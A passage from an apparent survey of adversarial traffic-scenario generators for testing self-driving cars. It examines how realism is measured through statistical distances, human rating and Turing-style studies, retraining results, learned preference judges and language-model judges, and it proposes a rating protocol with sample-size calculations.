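Rowe and colleagues conclude that CtRL-Sim's collisions are more realistic than CAT's, and participants in their user study also preferred its adversaries. But CAT hit the tested car nearly twice as often as the most aggressive version of CtRL-Sim. Between tilts of 10 and −10, the fine-tuned version's distance rises by 0.048 as its hit rate rises by 15 points. If that trend stayed linear up to CAT's hit rate, the distance would be about 0.26, worse than CAT's 0.187. An extrapolation that long isn't reliable, but the comparison still doesn't show which method is more realistic at the same hit rate.

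### When measures of realism disagree

Nie and colleagues trained SAGE to reduce the penalties, which nobody did for CAT or SEAL, so comparing its low penalties with theirs favours SAGE. AdvTrajOpt, which adjusts a trajectory step by step to increase a reward, is a fairer comparison because the researchers gave it the same reward as SAGE. It hit the replayed car in 70.5% of scenes with a behaviour penalty of 4.50, and SAGE still did better on both measures. However, SAGE's fine-tuning used the same set of scenes as the test, which may have helped it.

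The penalties also cover only spinning, sharp turns and harsh acceleration, which are a small part of what makes driving unnatural. An adversary that steered smoothly into the tested car's path and hit it head-on might incur almost no penalty, even though researchers wanted to eliminate this kind of ramming.

The acceleration distances give a different ranking: at full strength, SAGE is further from recorded driving than either CAT or SEAL. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is because SAGE finds coherent situations that are rare in the data. That may be true, but one could say the same of any method with a large distance, so the explanation needs support from a measure that distinguishes rare but coherent behaviour from unrealistic behaviour.

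One of their results looks like an error. KING, a method that adjusts trajectories using a model of how cars steer, has a Wasserstein distance of 255 for speed. If the unit is metres per second, that is about 920 km/h. The researchers re-implemented KING for their simulator, so its figures may be weak evidence about the original method.

The measures conflict even more clearly in *Adv-BMT*. On 500 Waymo scenes, its adversary hit the tested car every time, compared with 47% for CAT, 58% for SEAL and 53% for STRIVE. Its accelerations were also closer to recorded driving than those of CAT or SEAL, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.435 against 0.480 and 0.561. But it hit a background vehicle in 39% of scenes, the highest rate of the four methods, while SEAL had the lowest at 26%. The paper treats such collisions as a sign of unrealistic interaction.

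The main cause probably isn't that the background vehicles replayed their recorded paths. The rate was still 37% in a second version of the method, which lets the surrounding traffic respond to the adversary.

Rowe and colleagues count a low speed at collision as a sign of realism. A slow collision is milder, but real crashes happen at all speeds. To know whether 6 metres per second is more realistic than 7, one would need to compare them with the speeds of real crashes in similar situations.

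Besides measuring how the vehicles moved, Stoler and colleagues compared the outcomes of encounters under SEAL with and without RCG, using scenes where both produced a collision or came close to one. With RCG there were more near misses, more glancing impacts and more collisions in which the tested car ran into the adversary, but fewer in which one vehicle struck another squarely from the side. In one scene, SEAL's adversary merges straight into the tested car, while RCG's cuts in and narrowly misses it. They argue that this is more like real crashes, in which people often try to soften the impact. In their crash videos, they had labelled 142 cases of braking and 86 of swerving that made the situation safer.

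But a weaker adversary would also produce more near misses, and RCG did weaken the attack. When the tested car replayed its recorded path, it failed in 82% of scenes against CAT and 51% against CAT with RCG. Comparing the mix of impacts with the mix in the crash videos would show whether RCG made the attacks more realistic or just milder.

RCG's other results for realism are mixed. It reduced SEAL's Wasserstein distance for acceleration by 27%, from 0.160 to 0.117, but CAT's by only 3%. The distance for yaw, the direction the vehicle points, was about 0.135 for every version of CAT and SEAL and 0.134 in unmodified scenes, so this measure can't distinguish the adversaries from normal traffic.

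### Why the results don't give one ranking

Each of these papers tests its methods on the same scenes with the same measures, so a reader can compare methods within a paper. Across papers, results for the same method vary widely. Against a replayed car, CAT succeeded 95% of the time in Nie and colleagues' test, and the car failed 82% of the time in Stoler and colleagues'. *Adv-BMT* reports a collision rate of 47% for CAT, and Rowe and colleagues report 61%, but against a car that could react. All the papers use Waymo recordings, but they choose different scenes, and Rowe and colleagues also use a different simulator.

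The ranking of the methods also changes between papers. CAT hits the tested car more often than SEAL in Nie and colleagues' test against the replayed car, but less often in *Adv-BMT*. SEAL's accelerations are more realistic than CAT's according to Stoler and colleagues, less realistic according to *Adv-BMT*, and about the same according to Nie and colleagues. If a method leads another by a few percentage points in one paper, a different choice of scenes might reverse the result.

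Measures with the same name can also differ. Rowe and colleagues average the Jensen–Shannon distance over speed, turning speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest vehicle, while *Adv-BMT* reports separate distances for speed and acceleration. Its 0.435 for acceleration therefore cannot be compared with Rowe and colleagues' 0.174.

The definitions of realism also conflict. SAGE's training heavily penalises leaving the road, while Stoler and colleagues don't penalise it.

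The newest methods are even harder to compare. Several use diffusion models, which generate a trajectory by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, the tester can nudge the result towards a goal such as hitting the tested car. In *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) generate the throttle, steering and brake commands together with the path, to reduce the mismatch between the planned movement and what the vehicle can do. They report a good balance between control and realism compared with adversaries trained by reinforcement learning and imitation. But they tested the method on Bench2Drive, a set of scenarios for the CARLA simulator, so the results don't show how it compares with CAT or SAGE on Waymo scenes.

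While generating a scene, the method in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* alternates between changing the adversary's trajectory to put the tested car in more danger and changing the tested car's trajectory to reduce that danger. This may make the attack less dependent on a car that never tries to escape. The paper uses Waymo scenes, but its baselines are a simple car-following rule and reduced versions of the same method, chosen to show what each component adds.

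### Retraining the tested car

When the tested software is a policy that learns, researchers can check whether an adversary's scenes are useful without defining naturalness. They train the policy on those scenes and then test it on new scenes. Sharif's retrained cars collided less, but a fall in collisions can hide other problems.

Stoler and colleagues trained cars on 400 scenes, either unmodified or altered by one of the adversaries, and tested the cars in ordinary scenes, harder scenes and five sets of scenes with adversaries. Cars trained against CAT succeeded in 36.8% of tests, compared with 36.1% for cars trained without an adversary. Training against CAT reduced the crash rate from 39.0% to 28.5% but increased the share of tests in which cars left the road from 24.9% to 34.7%, so in effect the cars had learned to avoid other vehicles by driving off the road.

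RCG reduced this side effect. Cars trained against CAT with RCG succeeded in 40.4% of tests, 3.6 percentage points more than cars trained against CAT alone. They crashed at almost the same rate but left the road less often. Adding RCG to SEAL raised success by 3.0 points, from 39.8% to 42.8%, again mainly because the cars stayed on the road more often. Stoler and colleagues report an average relative gain of 9.2%.

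CAT also made the cars fail more often than any other adversary. Across all the cars in the study, the average success rate was 32.1% against CAT and 39.2% against CAT with RCG. The harder scenes were thus worse for training, which is why Stoler and colleagues warn that highly critical scenes don't necessarily produce better drivers.

Nie and colleagues found similar side effects. They trained cars on 300 scenes and tested them on 70 others, with adversaries from three sources. One source was a simple rule that bends the adversary's path into that of the tested car. The table shows how often each car collided.

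| Trained against | SAGE scenes | CAT scenes | Rule-based scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Rule-based adversary | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |

Every car collided least, or nearly least, against the adversary it had trained with. Testing cars only on scenes from a paper's own method therefore tends to make that method look best.

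Every kind of adversary also reduced collisions, including the unrealistic rule-based one, so a drop in collisions after retraining is poor evidence that an adversary behaved naturally. The adversaries had different effects on speed and route completion. In the SAGE scenes, cars trained against the rule-based adversary were 32% slower than cars trained without an adversary and completed 50% of their routes on average, compared with 62%. Cars trained against CAT were 22% slower and completed 58%, while cars trained against SAGE kept their speed and completed 69%. Wang and colleagues' jaywalker had a similar effect on the car they tuned against it.

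These results suggest that unrealistic adversaries can teach a car to avoid collisions but make it drive timidly or erratically. However, SAGE's training also increased the strength of the attacks gradually, so some of its advantage may come from that schedule and not from more realistic behaviour.

In *Adv-BMT*'s experiments, keeping the attacks up to date also mattered, at least as much as the choice of adversary. In unmodified Waymo scenes, cars trained on a fixed set of CAT scenes had a 14% collision rate, the same as cars trained on ordinary scenes. The rate fell to 10% when CAT kept generating new attacks based on the car's latest driving. The same change lowered the rate from 11% to 9% for cars trained on *Adv-BMT*'s own scenes.

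Unmodified scenes are the best test here because they don't favor cars trained against any particular adversary. Of Stoler and colleagues' seven settings, the most informative is a set of 100 unmodified scenes that they selected for their relevance to safety. Cars trained without an adversary succeeded in 29.0% of these scenes, and cars trained against CAT in 29.5%. Training against SEAL raised the rate to 36.5%, and adding RCG to SEAL did not change it. Adding RCG to CAT raised the rate to 33.2%, but with only four training runs each, that gain of 3.7 points has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

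All of these cars drove poorly. Even in ordinary scenes, the ones trained without an adversary succeeded only half the time. A car like that still lacks basic skills, so almost any extra practice might help it. Software that already handles ordinary traffic well has fewer and subtler faults, so it may gain less from crude attacks, and the adversary's realism may matter more.

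## Asking people whether simulated driving looks human

Statistical measures of realism can rank the same adversaries differently, so researchers also ask people to judge the driving. Most adults have spent years watching other drivers merge, hesitate and misjudge gaps, and they may notice odd behavior that nobody thought to measure. Researchers have asked participants to pick the more human-looking of two clips, rate how realistic a single clip is, and say whether a person or a program is driving.

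### Choosing between two adversaries

Rowe and colleagues used paired clips to compare CtRL-Sim, which lets testers tilt an adversary towards worse driving, with CAT, which gives the adversary a fixed path. Both clips in a pair began from the same scene, and the same software drove the tested car. They coloured the adversary pink and left the tested car unmarked, because marking both cars had distracted viewers. They asked, "In which video does the pink vehicle behave more like a human driver?" Viewers could also call a tie, and the clips appeared in random order.

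The study had 24 volunteers and 271 pairs. CtRL-Sim received 123 votes and CAT 69, with 79 ties. CtRL-Sim therefore won 64% of the 192 votes that weren't ties. If those votes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 71%, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the result.

But the number of votes doesn't fit the design. Each volunteer was supposed to judge 30 pairs, which would give 720 votes, or about 2.7 per pair. The published votes add up to 271, the same as the number of pairs. Rowe and colleagues may have combined the votes on each pair into a single verdict, which would hide how often people disagreed about the same clips, but they don't explain the difference. In the text they call the result convincing, while in the caption to the tally they call it less conclusive than an earlier pilot study.

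A preference is also only relative, so someone can prefer one of two absurd manoeuvres. No pair included a recorded human driver. In the main experiment, CAT hit the tested car far more often than CtRL-Sim did. If the pairs had the same imbalance, some viewers may have chosen CtRL-Sim's clip only because nobody crashed in it. The description of the study doesn't include the share of clips with a collision or the tilt used for CtRL-Sim's adversary.

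### Rating one clip at a time

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, asked drivers to rate single clips. Their method searches for starting positions likely to lead to a failure, then uses an existing adversarial method to control the surrounding road users. In one version, those road users earn more reward the closer they get to the tested car, which could easily produce ramming.

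To check how realistic the failures were, Liang and colleagues picked 12 videos at random and recruited 30 experienced drivers through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. They asked, "How realistic are the surrounding vehicles' trajectories in this video?" Drivers answered on a scale from 1 ("very unrealistic") to 5 ("very realistic") and had to explain any rating below 3.

Liang and colleagues report that every video had a median rating above 3 and that only video 8 had a mean below 3. If both are true, drivers were sharply split on video 8: at least 15 of the 30 gave it a 4 or 5, and the other 15 gave it less than 2 on average. However, the paper also describes the medians as "neutral" or higher, so the median for video 8 may have been exactly 3, in which case the drivers could have disagreed less sharply.

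Overall, the drivers agreed well. Liang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Fleiss' kappa, which counts a 4 and a 5 as closer together than a 1 and a 5:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The drivers' kappa was 0.714, which would correspond to about 89% agreement if, for example, chance alone produced 60%. The drivers judged the videos similarly, but they could still have shared misconceptions about crashes.

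Two of the drivers' objections show that such judgements can vary in quality. One driver doubted that the events in video 3 would happen in the real world. Liang and colleagues think the driver meant a collision between two vehicles that were changing lanes at the same time, but real drivers sometimes collide this way. Another driver complained that the vehicles in video 12 were constantly changing lanes. This is a better reason for doubt, because it is hard to think of a goal that would lead several drivers to do that.

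A rating is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. An adversary that scored an average of 3.5 would be doing very well if drivers gave real near misses the same score, but badly if they gave them 4.8. Liang and colleagues don't describe showing any real traffic for comparison.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports much higher ratings. Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 videos and gave them an average of 4.765 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.934 for danger. Averages that high require at least 76% of the plausibility ratings and 93% of the danger ratings to be the top mark. The ratings were so close to the maximum that the study could hardly have detected a more realistic method. They may reflect excellent videos or generous raters.

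The same paper describes a case in which several background vehicles made subtle, coordinated movements that left the tested car no safe escape. A viewer could find every vehicle in such a scene plausible, yet the crash might not expose any flaw that developers could fix.

### Guessing who is driving

Other researchers have adapted the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge in a driving version watches a car, shares the road with it or rides in it.

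Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, linked two driving simulators so that one car could cut in ahead of another. A person always drove the car that stayed in its lane. The car that cut in had one of four drivers:

- a person, whom the researchers told to overtake
- a "pre-optimised" model, which balances safety, comfort and progress using a plan worked out in advance
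- a model from game theory, which weighs safety against the space it would gain
- a rule-based model, which keeps a constant speed and changes lanes only when it calculates that it has enough time

In one study, each driver was recorded from four starting positions, and 92 people watched the 16 clips and decided whether the driver was human. In a small follow-up, participants drove the other car themselves and answered the same question.

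| Driver of the car that cut in | Share of viewers who answered "human" | Share of participants at the wheel who answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 69% | 75% |
| Pre-optimised model | 74% | 62.5% |
| Game-theory model | 63% | 62.5% |
| Rule-based model | 35% | 12.5% |

The viewers took the real person for a machine 31% of the time. Across all four drivers, about 49% of their judgements were right, which is no better than chance. They noticed that the rule-based model was different, but their judgements showed no significant difference between the person and either of the other two models. That doesn't prove there was none, and the pre-optimised model's higher score doesn't mean it drove more like a human than the person did. Woo and Ahn argue that the target should be the score real drivers get.

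Every percentage in the follow-up is a multiple of 12.5, which is what eight judgements per driver would produce, so the differences between the first three drivers could easily be due to chance. The participants' explanations may be more useful than their votes. Participants found a cut-in more human when the sideways speed rose and then fell, and less human when the steering changed suddenly at the start or the car slowed down while crossing the lane marking. Woo and Ahn then adjusted the pre-optimised model to steer more gradually and brake later.

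*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also has the judge drive. The judge goes straight through a junction, aggressively or cautiously, while a person or a model turns left in another simulator. The judge then says which it was and gives a confidence from 1 to 5. The paper concludes that its model is already quite close to real drivers. This would be a hard test for an adversary, because the judge can speed up or hold back and see whether the other car responds. CAT's adversary would probably fail, since it follows its path whatever the judge does.

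A test on real roads gives passengers even more evidence to judge from. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, recruited 69 people to ride in the back of an automated car in Guangzhou, China, with a thick curtain hiding the driver's area. The 3.4-kilometre route had three stages, and on each one either a person or software from the company WeRide drove, chosen at random. Passengers then answered "AI", "not sure" or "human", scored as 0, 0.5 and 1.

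When the software drove, the 95% confidence interval for the average score was 0.26 to 0.40, so passengers tended to recognise it. When a person drove, the interval was 0.38 to 0.55, which is consistent with guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that passengers could tell the drivers apart and that the software failed the test.

Some of this result may come from a general tendency to answer "AI", which would be understandable in people who have just got into a self-driving car. Of the 69 passengers, 23 worked for WeRide. This tendency would lower both drivers' scores, so the difference between the scores is more informative than how far either is from 0.5. The midpoints of the two intervals differ by about 0.14, which would be about 2.4 standard errors if the two sets of ratings were independent. That is moderate evidence that the passengers noticed a real difference.

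All three tests used ordinary driving. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied situations closer to the conflicts that adversaries create. They trained simulated drivers and pedestrians on 336 real junction encounters in which the time to collision fell below five seconds, and then further in the CARLA simulator. They report that judges in a Turing test couldn't distinguish the resulting evasive movements from real ones.

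This result is encouraging for simulating how people react to danger. But Pu and colleagues trained their road users to avoid collisions, so it doesn't show that an adversary trained to cause them would pass. Five seconds is also long enough that some of the encounters may have been fairly ordinary.

### Graphics, viewpoint and knowing the ending

People can judge a clip by things unrelated to the driving. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, had 50 participants watch tests in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG.tech, on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. The participants then rated the realism of the scenarios and explained their ratings.

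The researchers sorted the explanations into 141 positive and negative points. The largest group, with 46 points, was about the appearance of things such as the weather, the landscape and the cars. Only ten points were about traffic rules and common sense on the road, such as stopping at a red light. One participant complained about the grass and the horizon, which was a reasonable answer to such a broad question but gives no evidence about whether the other road users drove like people.

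Viewpoint also affected how real the simulation seemed. Of 18 points about immersion, 16 were positive, and one participant found the simulation more real from inside the car than from outside. Birchler and colleagues also found that judgements of realism varied with age. Asked separately about safety, participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed, but the headset made no significant difference.

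The viewpoint can change what a rater notices about an adversary. A rater watching from above can see a car closing in for several seconds, but the same car may seem to appear suddenly when viewed from the driver's seat. An overhead view also makes it harder to sense how fast everyone is travelling. Two studies that use different views could therefore reach different conclusions about the same manoeuvre.

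It helps to ask raters about graphics and driving separately. *ReactDrive* (2026) presents a network that generates video of how traffic would respond to a car's actions. 34 raters compared its videos with those of five other models. They judged separately whether the other road users reacted appropriately, whether the car followed its instructions, how good the picture was and which video they preferred overall. Raters saw the videos without the models' names, placed left or right at random, and completed 623 of the 680 comparisons. *ReSim* (2025), which presents another video generator, similarly asked 15 participants to judge visual realism separately from how well the car followed its path.

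Asking separate questions about the picture and the driving may not be enough, because a rater who likes the picture may also rate the driving more favorably. Drawing every clip with the same graphics is safer, and it is easy when researchers have the vehicles' positions.

The ending can also influence judgements. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. After seeing a collision, a viewer may decide that an ordinary lane change was reckless, or that the tested car should have detected the danger in advance. The same viewer might have considered the lane change normal if it had ended in a near miss. Adversaries that cause more crashes could therefore look less human even when they drive the same way.

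Real crashes can also look wrong. Stoler and colleagues found that drivers in them often leave the road or fail to react, and someone who expects a driver to brake before a collision might call such footage fake. Most people have seen very few real crashes, so they may be comparing the clip with crashes in films. Selecting adversaries by how human they look could therefore remove some of the most realistic failures.

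### Human-like, frequent and useful

Even an unbiased rater has to decide what "realistic" means. Rahmani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed practical definition. Some researchers want simulated traffic to match real statistics, others want plausible reactions to anything the tested car does, and others want to reproduce recorded behaviour or the mental processes behind it. If the question doesn't specify a definition, raters may use different ones.

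People are probably much better at judging whether a driver could behave in a certain way than how often it happens. Someone who sees two cut-ins a day for 30 years will see about 22,000. If a particular kind occurs in one in a million cut-ins, that person has only a 2% chance of ever having seen it. Experience alone can't tell them whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion, a difference that would change an estimated crash rate by a factor of 1,000.

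Viewers who see a single clip also miss behaviour that looks strange only when it is repeated. For example, an agent might drift out of its lane whenever the tested car is alongside and never otherwise.

A human-like failure isn't necessarily useful. Most drivers would recognise the mistake of merging three metres ahead of another car, but the car behind may have no way to avoid the crash. A simulated car that crosses a whole lane in half a second would look absurd, but the crash might still reveal that the tested car brakes too late. A single realism score would rank the first failure above the second, which is the wrong order for a developer looking for faults.

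### A proposed protocol

The protocol below is a proposed way to decide whether an adversary behaves like a person in a particular kind of conflict, such as a cut-in. Several of its parts come from the studies above, but it is not an established method.

1. Find real near misses of the same kind and mix them in with the adversary's clips, without telling raters which are which.
2. Match the scenes, so that real and simulated clips have similar roads, speeds, traffic and starting gaps. Draw them all with the same plain graphics, from the same viewpoint, and mark the vehicle to judge.
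3. Cut each clip one second before the impact or, in a near miss, one second before the vehicles are closest. Show the complete clips to a separate group of raters.
4. Ask three separate questions. Could a person have driven the marked vehicle like this? In 1,000 similar situations, how many drivers would do it? Could an attentive driver in the other car still avoid a collision?
5. Recruit crash investigators as well as ordinary drivers, and report their answers separately.
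6. Publish the number of judgements, the treatment of ties and unfinished sessions, the agreement on each question and the results for the real clips.

The real near misses provide the standard that most of the studies lack. Suppose that raters think a person could have driven the marked vehicle in 80% of the real clips and 70% of the simulated ones. The adversary's 70% is then a good result, because the most it could reasonably be expected to reach is about 80%. More suspicious raters might give 50% and 38%. Signal detection theory, which Li and colleagues also used to analyse their passengers' answers, separates that suspicion from the ability to tell the clips apart:

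d′ = z(share of real clips judged human) − z(share of simulated clips judged human)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Both groups of raters have a d′ of about 0.3, so they distinguish the clips about equally well. For Woo and Ahn's viewers, d′ was about 0.9 for the rule-based model and 0.2 for the game-theory model. It was slightly below zero for the pre-optimised model, because more viewers thought that model was human than thought the actual person was.

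Unless the real and simulated clips show similar scenes, raters could recognise the simulated ones from the setting. For example, if all the real near misses came from a motorway and the adversary attacked at city junctions, raters might learn to tell the two apart without looking at the driving. The reconstructions from naturalistic driving studies could supply the real clips. Near misses probably leave out many drivers who never reacted, so researchers should add real crashes where they have them.

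Cutting the clips before the ending prevents raters from judging by the outcome. It also prevents them from recognizing the real clips by the lack of a crash, since every real near miss ends without one. However, the cut would hide an adversary that drives normally until the last second and then swerves into the tested car, so some raters need to see the complete clips. If they rate the adversary as much less human than the first group does, the researchers can check whether ratings of the real clips drop as much when raters see the ending. A similar drop would suggest hindsight, while a larger drop for the adversary would suggest that its final movements look strange.

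The three questions separate cases that a single score would mix up. A wrong-way driver who comes over a crest 100 metres ahead should get "yes" for possible, "very few" for frequency and "no" for avoidable. A cut-in 20 metres ahead at a moderate closing speed should get "yes", "many" and "yes". The frequency answers are best treated as impressions to check against recordings. Researchers can compare the avoidability answers with a calculation of how quickly the tested car would have had to respond.

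Crash investigators know how people behave before a collision, including drivers who do nothing to avoid it. They could recognise a realistic failure that ordinary drivers, who mostly see driving that goes well, would dismiss. But because investigators study driving that went wrong, they may overestimate how often people drive that way. If investigators accept a manoeuvre that ordinary drivers reject, researchers should look for it in crash records before discarding it.

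Researchers should publish the percentage of agreement next to kappa, because kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. Suppose two raters each call 95% of the clips human. By chance alone, they would give the same answer about 90.5% of the time. If they actually agree on 92% of the clips, kappa is only about 0.16. Researchers should also publish the spread of answers for each clip, which would show whether a clip like Liang and colleagues' video 8 had divided the raters or left most of them undecided.

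### How many judgements are enough

Suppose researchers want to compare two adversaries by asking which of two matched clips looks more human. If there is no difference, each adversary should win half the votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

independent judgements. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk in a two-sided test and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. The number changes quickly with the size of the preference.

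| True preference | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

Ties increase the number of votes needed. If 29% of votes are ties, as in CtRL-Sim's study, researchers must collect about 274 votes to get 194 that are not ties. CtRL-Sim's 192 votes without ties would have been almost enough if they had been independent.

Votes from the same person usually aren't independent, because someone who dislikes sudden braking will mark it down every time. A common correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the requirement rises from 194 judgements to about 563, which would take 29 people. Votes on the same pair of clips are also correlated, so it is better to use many scenes than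 to collect many votes on a few.

Researchers also have to count the judgements for each pair of models separately. The 623 completed comparisons in *ReactDrive* cover five rival models, or about 125 for each. Even if those 125 were all independent, the chance of detecting a 60% preference would be only about 61%.

A very small study will miss almost any difference, so finding none is not enough to show that people can't tell simulated driving from real driving. To support that claim, researchers first have to say how small a difference they would ignore, then calculate how many judgements they need. For example, they might accept any rate of correct guesses between 40% and 60% in a test where chance gives 50%. If people really are guessing, the study needs about 215 independent judgements for an 80% chance of confirming that the true rate lies in that range.

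At half a minute each, 563 judgements take raters less than five hours in total, so a developer can easily use this method to compare two finished adversaries. Asking people about every episode during training is much less practical, because an adversary may produce thousands of episodes before it learns anything. Some researchers therefore train a model on people's preferences and use it to rate the episodes instead.

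## Replacing human judges with learned models

Rating a million training episodes at half a minute each would take a person about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work, and training would have to pause until the ratings arrived. A learned judge predicts how people would rate each episode, so that training can use its score as a reward.

Human judges take longer to compare simulations with more traffic. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, had five people rank 500 pairs of simulations by realism. On average a pair took 0.7 seconds with one road user in the scene, 9.8 seconds with 20 and 42.1 seconds with 80. The 0.7-second figure is suspicious, since nobody can watch two clips of several seconds in that time, but it makes sense that busier scenes take longer. Tian and Goel estimate that one person would have needed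 633 days to label the data for their experiments. Ahmadi and colleagues call human labelling on this scale impractical, which is partly why they trained their simulator on the Sim Agents score instead.

A learned judge must match people's ratings on average, and it must also work on behaviour unlike anything in its own training data, because adversarial training keeps producing new kinds of driving. To be useful for judging adversaries, it has to distinguish a crash that a person might cause from a contrived one.

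### TrafficRLHF

Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, built such a judge for ordinary traffic. Their method, TrafficRLHF, borrows a technique that developers use to train chatbots:

1. They took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, and generated five versions of each with a diffusion model called CTG. While generating a scene, they steered CTG away from collisions.
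2. Labellers with driving experience watched the five versions and picked the most realistic, or rejected all five. If they rejected all five, the original recording counted as the winner.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each winner a higher score than the versions it beat.
4. Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned traffic models to raise this score, while keeping each model's original training objective so that it didn't chase the score alone.

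In the third step, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the winner's score, r₂ is the loser's, and σ converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the winner. A difference of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. A scene's score is the average over its time steps, so half a second of bizarre driving makes up only 5% of the score for a ten-second scene.

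As Cao and colleagues added labels, the reward model's accuracy quickly levelled off and then became more variable. They suspected overfitting, so they used a version trained on only 200 samples. They tested the fine-tuned CTG on 100 other scenes, steering it towards five goals. In the table, failures are the average share of road users that collided or left the road. The realism deviation is a Wasserstein distance from recorded driving, averaged over forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk.

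| Goal given to CTG | Failures before | Failures after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| Stay on the road | 0.455 | 0.214 | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Reach a waypoint | 0.387 | 0.341 | 0.564 | 0.734 |
| Hold a target speed | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.855 | 0.732 |
| Obey a speed limit | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.359 | 0.361 |

Fine-tuning cut failures by 80% when the goal was to avoid collisions, the same goal Cao and colleagues had used to generate the labelled scenes. It helped much less with the speed goals, and made accelerations less realistic when vehicles had to reach a waypoint. Cao and colleagues think steering towards a position or speed may have overpowered what the model learned from the labels.

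The same reward model also improved two traffic models that were not used in the labelling, so one set of labels can serve several simulators. Failures fell from 0.314 to 0.23 for BITS and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TrafficGen.

Cao and colleagues also report that CTG's "reward cost", a measure of human preference on which lower is better, fell from 13.21 to 3.7. But the reward model produces this score, so the drop mainly shows that the training worked, as with Wachi's own-failure rates. Cao and colleagues don't report asking people to compare the traffic before and after fine-tuning. The acceleration results are more independent evidence of realism, since no labeller scored them directly.

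### Why a learned judge may reject every crash

In ordinary traffic, a judge is usually right to penalize crashes. Before fine-tuning, more than a quarter of CTG's road users failed within ten seconds even when the model was set to avoid collisions, a far higher rate than in real traffic.

The same judge could make an adversary useless if it has mainly learned to penalise crashes. The recordings in nuScenes show ordinary driving, and a recording won whenever the labellers rejected all five simulated versions. Crashes must therefore have been much more common among the losing versions than the winning ones, although Cao and colleagues don't give the numbers. A network can predict many of these choices just by detecting crashes. The sharp fall in failures fits this explanation, but it also fits a judge that recognises good driving more generally.

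Suppose an adversary earns 10 points for making the tested car crash, and a learned judge subtracts 12 points from any episode with a crash. The adversary scores highest by leaving the tested car alone. If the developer raises the reward to 20, each crash earns a net 8 points, whether the adversary cut in like an impatient driver or rammed the tested car head-on. The penalty doesn't favor the more natural crash, so the adversary will learn whichever attack works more often, probably ramming.

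Tian and Goel show how easily a learned judge can pick up the wrong cue. They trained a network to distinguish recorded human driving from simulated driving, which it did with 83% accuracy, and then used it to rank pairs of simulated scenes. A scene in which vehicles zigzagged slightly but otherwise behaved like human drivers received a 19% chance of being the preferred one. A scene in which vehicles moved smoothly but behaved oddly, for example by getting stuck on the road, received 88%. Human recordings are mostly smooth and the simulator's output was not, so the network had learned to reward smoothness. TrafficRLHF runs a similar risk whenever a recording is ranked above five simulated scenes.

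Sometimes researchers deliberately design the measure to penalize crashes. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), which presents a system for editing driving videos, measures "traffic realism" by having GPT-4o estimate how often vehicles collide or leave the road. This suits videos of ordinary traffic, but an adversary that perfectly reproduced a real accident would score badly.

The remedy is to train the judge on pairs of episodes that both end in a crash. Detecting the crash then doesn't help, so the network has to learn from what the drivers did beforehand. For instance, labellers could compare a reconstructed real collision with a ramming attack, or two attacks by different adversaries.

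### Asking a language model

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about driving, so they might be able to judge realism without labels. In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on GPT-3.5, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. They described each scenario in text, listing the position, rotation, velocity and angular velocity of the tested car and one other vehicle every half second, along with the road and the weather. Each model then classified the scenario as realistic or unrealistic.

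The test used 64 scenarios from a public dataset and 512 variants, each of which changed one of the other vehicle's four quantities by 1%. Wu and colleagues asked about every scenario ten times. If a model answered "realistic" a times for the original and b times for the variant, its robustness score for that pair was

robustness = (a + b) / 2 + min(a, b) − |a − b|

The score runs from −5 to 20. It rewards a model for calling both scenarios realistic and penalises it for treating them differently.

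However, all 576 scenarios were meant to be realistic. A program that ignored the description and always answered "realistic" would have a = b = 10 for every pair and get the maximum score of 20. The test therefore can't show whether a model would ever reject a contrived attack, which is the main thing a developer needs from it.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (*A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, 2025) turned the test into a tool called DriveRLR and ran it on three newer models, using the same original scenarios and score. The last column of the table gives the approximate score of a program that answers at random, calling originals and variants alike "realistic" as often as the model does.

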